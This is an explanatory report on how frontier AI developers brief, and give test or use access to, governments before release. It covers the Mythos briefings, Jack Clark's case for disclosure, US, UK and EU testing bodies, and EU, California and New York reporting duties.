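# Government access to frontier AI models before public release

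## What does it mean for a government to see an AI model before release?

Government access before release means that a company lets officials learn about, test or work with an advanced AI model before the public can. The company, called the developer, trains the model and decides when to release it. These arrangements concern frontier models, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute in Washington, defines in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. Because that standard rises as newer models appear, a model stops being a frontier model within a year or so. The centre considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders among American developers. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such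 as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

A model that can find flaws in software can help attackers as well as the software's owners. The case for early government access is that a few weeks' notice lets the owners find the flaws first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues more broadly that governments must understand such systems.

### Weights, safeguards and evaluations

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces for a given input. Training is the process that finds these numbers. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw a model much as a streaming service can remove a song from its catalogue. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the developer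 can't withdraw those copies, just as a streaming service can't remove songs that listeners have already downloaded to keep.

Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. They include training that makes it refuse, filters that block certain requests or answers, and monitoring that catches misuse. A childproof cap on a bottle of pills does similar work. The cap leaves the pills exactly as strong as before, so anyone who wants to know how dangerous the bottle is has to find out both how strong the pills are and how hard the cap is to open. (The comparison is loose for refusal training, which alters the weights themselves.)

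An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares such testing to car crash tests, in which government staff run cars with dummies inside into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. AI evaluators also run controlled trials. For example, they may give a model a practice computer network to break into and record how far it gets. But the comparison is limited, as Burke points out. People use a general-purpose model in ways that no tester thought of, whereas a car can hit a wall in only a limited number of ways. The American centre that runs these trials also works through voluntary agreements and standards.

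### The life of a model, and where officials come in

A developer first trains the model over weeks or months, adjusting its weights until it predicts text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. Officials rarely have a finished model to test during this stage, but they can get notice that one is coming. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, and the developer may learn this while training is still under way. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the Commerce Department testing centre it houses has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

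The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff start using the model to write code and do research, often before anyone outside has heard of it. Officials know about a model at this stage only if the developer tells them or hands it over, as some developers do. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total appears to include tests done after release, and it doesn't show how many of the models were unreleased.

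Governments get access to models mainly through testing. The developer's staff test the model, and outside companies and government evaluators may test it too, often using a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. In practice, testing starts during training and continues after release, although it has its own place in the sequence. The developer may be using the model internally for much of that time.

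A limited release gives the model to selected organisations before the public, or instead of it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government. It said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of "trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with officials. In a limited release, a government may therefore receive the model itself and may also have a say in when others do.

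General release makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, release changes who may send it requests but not where the weights are kept. Releasing an open-weight model makes the weights permanently public. Officials who had no earlier access can now start testing, but without a head start on the public. This is usually their position with foreign models. The American centre has assessed the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which a government can download without an agreement with the developer.

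Developers keep changing a model after release. They retrain it, change its filters, connect it to new tools and put out successors under nearly the same name, so a test result strictly holds only for the version evaluators tested. The American agreements allow for this by also covering assessment after release. A release can also be reversed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. That was possible because Anthropic held the weights, whereas no order could have recalled copies from thousands of private computers.

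### Information, testing and use

At each of these stages, a government may get one of three things from a developer. The most limited is information. In a briefing or a longer written report, company staff tell officials what a model can do, what risks they have found and when they plan to release it. Officials learn only what the developer has found and chosen to share. They can ask questions, but they cannot check the answers against the model.

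Evaluators who can test the model run their own tasks on it and see the results directly. This lets them confirm the developer's account, contradict it or find something the developer missed. How much they learn depends on how long they have the model, which version they get and how skilled they are at testing.

Use is a separate kind of access. A ministry, an army or an intelligence service uses the model as a tool to write software, sift documents or find weaknesses in its own networks or someone else's. Officials who use a model every day learn a good deal about how it behaves. They may still learn very little about what it would do for a determined criminal, because their version normally has its safeguards in place and their work gives them no reason to try to break them.

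People confuse information, testing and use because all three are called "access" and the same few companies grant them to the same government, often in the same months. For example, a short May 2026 news item by MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, reports new agreements that let the government test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also mentions recent deals between the Pentagon and major technology firms, which fall under use, and Anthropic's discussions with officials about its Claude Mythos Preview model, which fall under information. The item doesn't support the conclusion that the government had tested Mythos or that the Pentagon had bought the right to test models, but a hurried reader could draw either one.

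Some arrangements involve both testing and procurement. The testing centre has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI through a service called USAi. This testing is meant to show whether a product suits an agency's work, rather than whether its release would endanger the public.

None of the three is itself a power to forbid a release. People disagree about whether the US government acquired such a power in practice during 2026.

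### The official bodies

The American testing centre is a small part of the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The same page lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among its tasks, so the centre also acts to some degree as an advocate abroad for the industry it tests. It receives $10 million a year, and ABC News reported that it had no permanent head in November 2026.

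This centre has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In the Department of Commerce announcement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects a change of vocabulary across the government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.

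The order applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the term "superintelligence", at least for now, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains. Many other writings use the term for a machine far more capable than any human, but CAISSI tests the same sort of model that CAISI did.

The centre's last renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, happened in October 2026 or within a few days either side. The new name uses the order's term, so it almost certainly came no earlier than 29 September. NIST quickly updated its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which shows a last edit on 30 September 2026. By 8 November the Associated Press was calling the centre CAISSI and noting that it had "until recently" used the older name. Almost everything to do with early access before the renaming happened under the name CAISI.

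The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up an early-access arrangement under which the NSA's director determines which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

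The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It has run joint tests with its American counterpart, including at least one before a model's release. Its budget is about eight times its counterpart's.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the American and British institutes, it has statutory powers. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself. However, most of the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so the office has less power over a model before release than after.

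### A short chronology

- **August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces the first American testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **June 2025:** Lutnick turns the institute into CAISI, which later renegotiates both agreements.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
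- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which leads to a voluntary framework for early access.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department applies export controls to Mythos and Fable.
- **26 June 2026:** OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 a limited release at the government's request; on 8 July Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch.
- **Early August 2026:** The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework and does not publish it.
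- **29 September 2026:** Trump orders the change to "super intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*.
- **24 November 2026:** CAISSI asks for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do.

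## Why does Jack Clark say governments must know about advanced AI?

On 13 April 2026, Jack Clark said at Semafor World Economy, a conference in Washington, that Anthropic was discussing its new model, Claude Mythos, with the Trump administration. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, and he promised similar talks about the company's next models. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) shortens the sentence, but Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) gives a longer version, in which Clark also calls for "new ways for the government to partner with a private sector" whose products affect national security as well as the economy. So he was asking for a lasting working relationship, starting with the Mythos talks.

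Anthropic was then suing part of the same government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its software for "all lawful uses". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insisted on limits covering mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's tools. Alper (2026), in *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model*, reported for Reuters that a federal appeals court in Washington had declined to block the label in the week before Clark spoke, although another court had ruled the other way. Clark called this "a narrow contracting dispute" that should not get in the way of national security. Alper added that nobody outside the talks yet knew which agencies were taking part or what the talks covered.

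Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April and given it only to selected organisations, after the model found unknown security flaws in every major web browser and operating system. Clark nevertheless told the conference that Mythos was "not a special model". He said that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that open-source models from China would have the same abilities within a year and a half.

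Clark's forecast about rivals has held up fairly well. Less than eleven weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials saw similar dangers in a competitor's model. Clark may have overestimated how long open models would take to catch up. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, at most half of Clark's figure. Both forecasts matter to his argument. If several companies will produce such models every year, governments need a standing arrangement rather than a single briefing, but each early look gives them only some months before the same abilities are available to anyone.

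### The 2021 proposal

Clark had been collecting this sort of information for a decade. As a Bloomberg reporter, he printed out AI research papers and graphed progress in image recognition and Atari games. He left journalism in 2016 to work on AI. In 2021, the year Anthropic began, he and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described how governments should use such graphs.

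In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that companies were putting AI into use faster than governments could find out about it. Officials were caught off guard when Clearview AI and others spread face recognition, when deepfakes became easy to make, and when recommendation systems on YouTube and Facebook helped to radicalise people. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had no regular figures on AI. They mostly called in experts when something came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too haphazard and slow.

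Their remedy is measurement and monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about, for instance, how well a system does a task or whether it treats people fairly. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to detect changes. A government that did both could notice, for example, that AI tools for attacking software were improving much faster than tools for defending it, and could then put money into defence.

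Some of the measuring would cover products already on sale. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that the performance of commercial face-analysis systems varied with people's gender and skin type, and IBM changed its system in response. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems, found large demographic differences and published some 1,200 extra pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark admired both efforts but wanted continuous testing rather than occasional audits, partly because companies keep updating their systems and partly because a firm that expects regular tests has a reason to fix problems early. They also pointed out that Gender Shades had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so public spending on measurement had made the outside audit possible.

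The rest would cover abilities still in development. Governments could follow scores on standard tests such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on harder variants that use confusing photographs or pictures of cartoons and sculptures. A system that improves only on the ordinary photographs is not becoming more dependable. In medicine, NHSx, the body then improving digital technology in Britain's health service, could assess the state of diagnostic AI, find useful health data and run competitions. Robotics is harder to measure because physical tests are expensive and laboratories differ. Their example was a contest Amazon ran from 2015 to 2017, in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. They understood that Amazon stopped because progress had been slower than it hoped, which would be useful to know when planning for job losses in warehouses. They also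 suggested monitoring who uses very large amounts of computing power, because this gives an early sign of who will soon have a powerful language model.

Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, governments would set the aims and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities and companies could do some of the work under contract. They argued that measurements made inside government are more likely to fit the decisions officials face, and that the work trains public servants who can then advise colleagues. They warned that without an active government role, industry could capture the standards and end up evaluating its own work.

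Jack Clark and Jess Whittlestone proposed in "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" (2021) that governments measure and monitor AI systems. If governments didn't, Clark and Whittlestone expected companies to release harmful products that governments had no tools to deal with. They also expected new AI systems to surprise policymakers, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and private money to fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests.

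These predictions are hard to judge, because Britain and the United States did set up testing institutes in the years that followed. Even so, the predicted surprise still happened. The Stimson Center describes an administration that wanted almost no AI rules until Mythos appeared. The June executive order and export controls followed within ten weeks. They were hurried, though they were executive actions rather than laws. The prediction about private measurement came true inside Clark's own company. He now heads the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic that publishes data on AI's economic effects and on how far AI is speeding up its own development. Its figures may well be sound, but officials who rely on them are using the kind of source that Clark and Whittlestone warned about.

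### From watching a field to seeing one model

Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for early access. In a footnote, they say governments would analyse what is commercially available and would not seek "privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer gets. They allowed one exception, which had become the main subject by 2026. In security work, industry and government might privately share confidential information about emerging threats.

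A government can follow AI as a field through published papers, test scores and products on the market, and it can compare companies with one another. An unreleased model has no customers and often no published results, so the developer decides whether and how officials can examine it, unless a law requires otherwise. Similarly, a health ministry can track influenza through hospital admissions without any company's permission, but it can examine a new drug before sale only if the manufacturer provides it.

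The information is also more specific and more dangerous if it leaks. A chart showing that research on automated hacking has doubled would do little harm in the wrong hands, but a bank's security team could learn almost nothing from it about what to fix. The team could use a list of unpatched browser flaws to fix each one, but a thief could use the same list to break in. A monitoring office can work in the open and take a year to study trends, while officials warned about a model due out next month have to work quickly and in private.

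### From telling to requiring

In April Clark described a voluntary step by Anthropic, and over the following months he asked for more. Early in June the BBC reported, in *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*, that Clark wanted a "brake pedal" for AI development but did not outline how to make one. He compared AI companies to the oil barons of a century ago, saying society eventually regulated them so that people no longer had to worry about the personalities in charge. The BBC also reported that Anthropic had, the same week, welcomed an executive order that left government testing voluntary.

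Clark explained his reasoning most clearly on 17 June, five days after the export controls, in an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He said that by default the technology would "remain largely unknown" to everyone except the companies building it. Co-host Joe Weisenthal asked whether AI researchers, a rather unrepresentative group, should decide what the public gets to hear. Clark agreed that they should not be the only ones deciding, and said that "disclosure should be required by law". He backed third-party testing for properties that matter to national security. He also distinguished testing a system before release from watching what it does in the world, which supports combining early access with the continuous monitoring proposed in 2021.

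Reason, a libertarian magazine, published Nick Gillespie's interview with Clark a week later, on 24 June. Gillespie spoke of a "government clampdown on Anthropic" and questioned Clark from the opposite side to the BBC. He asked, for example, whether market-based regulation would do better than the European Union's.

In September Clark told NPR that slowing AI down is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). In such a problem, everyone might be better off holding back, but nobody wants to do it alone.

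In October, Clark addressed the world's finance ministries at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. He complained that the toys he buys for his children face more regulation than the AI he works on, and he likened unregulated companies to a race car on the streets at night without brakes, according to the AFP story in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). Countries recognise each other's toy safety tests, and Clark proposed that many countries likewise accept a single test for AI, as 葛 (2026) reported in *“AI宛如高速夜行、没有刹车的F1赛车”，IMF年会聚焦AI狂飙* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On the same panel, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said that no single government knows enough to write effective detailed rules by itself, so companies must be involved. Whittlestone and Clark had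 identified the same information gap, but they wanted governments to close it by developing their own expertise.

The next day Clark gave a lecture there, which he published in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). In it, he describes his career as finding important information and telling the world about it. He says that AI's gains in coding and hacking are "bound up, inseparably", and he acknowledges his own culpability as someone who both reports on AI progress and helps cause it.

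### Testing the argument

Put together, Clark's statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The companies that build frontier models learn what those models can do before anyone else does.
2. What they learn bears on public safety.
3. Officials who find out early can use the knowledge in time to prevent harm.
4. Officials cannot get the same knowledge anywhere else.

If all of these premises hold, developers should inform governments before release. The premises don't settle whether governments should then be able to stop a release.

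Companies fairly obviously know first, since they have the model and others do not. Clark's own experience shows how far ahead of outsiders they can be. He went on paternity leave in November 2025, and when he came back in February the whole company worked differently. Its engineers were writing about eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2024. But companies do not know everything about their models. In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable, the public version of Mythos, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Officials therefore have reason to listen to a developer because it knows first, but they cannot assume it has found all the problems.

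If Mythos could do what Anthropic described, its abilities clearly bear on public safety. Flaws in every major browser affect nearly everyone who uses a computer, and Cyber Daily reported that 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos found were still unpatched. These figures came from Anthropic's testing, so in April officials were largely taking the company's word. Clark argued more generally on Odd Lots that a jet engine can go into an airliner or a missile, and governments treat the two differently, but an AI model's valuable abilities are also its dangerous ones. Briefings about danger will therefore nearly always contain commercial secrets too.

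The claim that officials can act in time is the weakest of the four. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) compares politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can need several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something that transforms society. But officials can do some things quickly. Within days of Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had met bank executives and encouraged them to use the model to look for weaknesses, according to a Bloomberg report that Cyber Daily cites. Because the meeting followed the public announcement, it shows that officials can react fast, but not that a private briefing helped them.

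A more recent case has the same limit. By 3 December 2026, three American security bodies had issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography, and eight companies including Anthropic had joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reported the statements in *AI #197*, does not say who told whom first. Warnings can also arrive faster than anyone can respond to them. The Stimson Center points out that Mythos finds flaws but does not solve the problem of patching them, and that software owners already struggle with the reports they get. A few weeks' notice is therefore of very little use to a legislature, though it is valuable to officials who can call the right companies.

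The last premise, that nobody else could supply the knowledge, is too strong. Outside groups can measure a company's pace, and in November one of them concluded that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Former employees also speak out. In September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic posted warnings that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. Rivals report one another, as Amazon did, and governments can still use the public sources that Whittlestone and Clark listed. From all of these, a government can learn that powerful hacking models are coming or that a released one has a flaw, but it could not reliably have learned in March 2026 what Mythos would do to a particular browser. The developer is the only dependable source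 on a specific unreleased model, and even then a government would learn more from testing the model than from the developer's account.

### Objections

Anthropic had a lot to gain from telling the government about Mythos. By 16 April, three days after Clark's speech, the White House was discussing using Mythos in federal agencies despite the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A source close to the negotiations told Axios it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to deprive itself of the new model. A critic inside the administration complained to Axios that the company was using its "Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Clark also has a personal stake. He appeared on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September with a fortune of $15.5 billion, according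 to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

A financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, though, and this argument predates the money. Government attention has also hurt Anthropic badly, as the June export controls showed. Since Clark has a stake in the matter, it makes sense to check his claims. His support for third-party testing counts in his favour, because testers who can try a model themselves don't need to trust him.

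The worry about state power is harder to answer. A government that learns what a hacking model can do may want to use it, and Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Stimson Center adds that the government can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that have displeased it, and fears that a few firms and agencies will end up controlling AI. When asked on Odd Lots whether the treatment of Anthropic was politically motivated, Clark said he couldn't speak to that, and argued for something "more subtle and technocratic" than the present system.

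One can reply that officials' ignorance would not have protected anyone. The Pentagon applied its label in March, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, using powers it already had. Limits on what officials may do with a model would protect people better than keeping officials uninformed. But private briefings do not create those limits, and they may make matters worse by showing officials which models are worth controlling while the public knows nothing.

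Another possible motive is publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is extremely good, and Anthropic has issued many such warnings. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in June the company called for a global pause while warning that AI might soon build itself. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that critics should attack AI companies for failing to deliver on their promises to benefit the world, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing", which does not address whether the warnings are marketing. Clark's remark that Mythos was not special is better evidence of sincerity, since few advertisers tell customers that competitors will soon sell the same thing. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the companies that make the browsers can check its central claim that the browsers had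 the flaws.

Finally, officials may listen carefully and do nothing. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that the natural way for their plan to fail was to create a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". They suggested starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for. Five years later, Clark said on Odd Lots that in a year or two he expected to show a policymaker a graph that had suddenly turned steep, "hoping they'll do something about it". The administration's record so far is mixed. It moved quickly on Mythos but also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the agency that helps defend the country's computer networks.

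Briefing officials at least makes it harder for them to excuse inaction by saying nobody warned them, but only if people outside the government know about the warning. If the briefing is confidential, voters and legislators can't ask what officials did in response. That is a good reason to take Clark's later demand for legally required public disclosure more seriously than the promise he made in April.

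## What do developers tell governments before release?

Developers tell governments about unreleased models in voluntary private briefings and in reports that some laws require. The briefings on Claude Mythos in spring 2026 are unusually well documented for private talks, although most public information about them comes from Anthropic.

### The Mythos briefings

Anthropic was talking to officials about Mythos before it announced the model on 7 April. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. By then, Fortune had obtained an unpublished company blog post describing Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

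According to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026), an unnamed Anthropic official told reporters after the announcement that the company had briefed senior officials across the government, including some at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and services such as power and water. The official said the briefings covered "what the model can do, where the risks are, and how we're managing them". Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* reports that they took place before the limited release and covered the model's uses in both attack and defence. CISA declined to comment on Mythos, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

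The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, a week before the release. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call with a slightly different list of participants, and says that a White House briefing on Mythos had worried Vance, who had until then championed deregulating AI. If both articles describe the same call, the White House briefing took place at least a week before Anthropic's announcement.

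On 7 April itself, Bessent and Powell met bank executives at the Treasury, including the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The timing suggests officials had used their advance knowledge, although the press had been writing about Mythos for more than a week and many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Three days later, the Bank of Canada met Canada's large lenders about the same risks.

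The talks soon moved from warnings to government use of Mythos. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote in an email that the White House budget office was setting up protections that could let agencies start using the model, the Miami Herald reported. Three days later White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Amodei. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and "start to plot a way forward". The White House called the meeting introductory and said it had covered "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology. A source told Axios that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting.

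CISA heard about Mythos early but waited months to use it. On 21 April Axios reported that the agency still did not have the model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce under the Trump administration. Until it had access, it could pass on Anthropic's warning but couldn't use the model to find out which government programs had flaws. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) cites three people who said that CISA was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs by early July.

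The officials who run the government's computers got briefings later than its leaders did. Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Federal technology leaders already knew that Mythos was dangerous but needed instructions for using it. Defense One (2026) reported in June on their private complaints that the office of the national cyber director, who advises the president, had not adequately briefed them on using the model to look for flaws.

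### What a briefing can and cannot show

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities and release plans to officials. A briefing can also cover who will get a model first and which weaknesses the developer has found in its safeguards. Officials can learn some of this only from the developer. For example, testing a model would not reveal its release date.

But the developer chooses which evidence officials see. If a company tells them that its model broke into eight of ten practice networks, they need to know whether anyone was defending those networks, how much help the model got and whether the company left out other tests. They cannot repeat the test on networks they choose unless they have the model. A company may play down a danger to look responsible or exaggerate it to sell a security product. Even an honest briefing omits flaws the company hasn't found, perhaps including the way around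 Fable's safeguards that Amazon reported.

Officials without access to the model have to judge a company's claims by how plausible they sound. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, asked on a podcast whether the Mythos warning was "a tactic". He concluded that it was "more on the real side", because models that get better at writing code should also get better at finding bugs (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). That argument is sensible, but it would apply to almost any good coding model, so it doesn't show how far Mythos in particular had advanced.

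European officials also had to assess Anthropic's Mythos model without access to it. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities, but she also confirmed that her office had no access to it (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Her office must have relied largely on what Anthropic and the model's users said about it. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that the European Commission counted four or five meetings with the company by mid-May.

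Information also loses detail as organizations pass it on. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin on the website of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), warned readers about the model on 28 April. Part of its description came from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was relaying what Anthropic had said. The office may have known more than it published, because a public bulletin can't draw on confidential filings, but anyone who relied on the bulletin was getting Anthropic's account at third hand.

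Private talks can also leave the public unsure what the two sides agreed. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". But *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay on the legal and policy website Just Security, says that the company made the decision on its own and that no government could have stopped it from releasing the model.

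### What the law requires

Federal law did not require Anthropic to hold any of these briefings. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required companies to report on their largest training runs and share their safety measures, but President Trump rescinded it. According to Just Security, California and New York are the only American jurisdictions with enforceable duties for frontier developers. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

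All three sets of rules use training computation as a rough sign of how powerful a model is. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The California and New York rules start at 10²⁶, ten times as many, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies can also sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

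| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will | European Commission | Two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: demand for information or access | A request from the Commission | Commission, including its AI Office | Set in the request | Documents and answers; for an evaluation, access to the model, possibly including source code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
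| EU AI Act: incident report | A serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | What happened and possible remedies | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code: model report | A signatory puts a systemic-risk model on the EU market | AI Office | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Capabilities, risk analysis, test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead | None under the code; the Act's fines cover the underlying duties |
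| California SB 53: release report | A developer above 10²⁶ operations deploys a new or substantially changed model | The public | At or before deployment | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| California SB 53: internal-use summary | A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Summary of the assessment | $1 million per violation |
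| California SB 53: incident report | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, short description, why it qualifies and whether internal use was involved | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act: incident report (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

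Most of these duties give officials little or no advance notice of a release. Developers can submit the EU model report and California's release report on the day the model goes on sale. The EU's notification may come months earlier, during training, but officials learn from it only that a large model is coming. California's summaries of internal use could be more informative, since they can cover unreleased models. The state exempts these summaries from its public-records law, so outsiders can't check whether they are useful.

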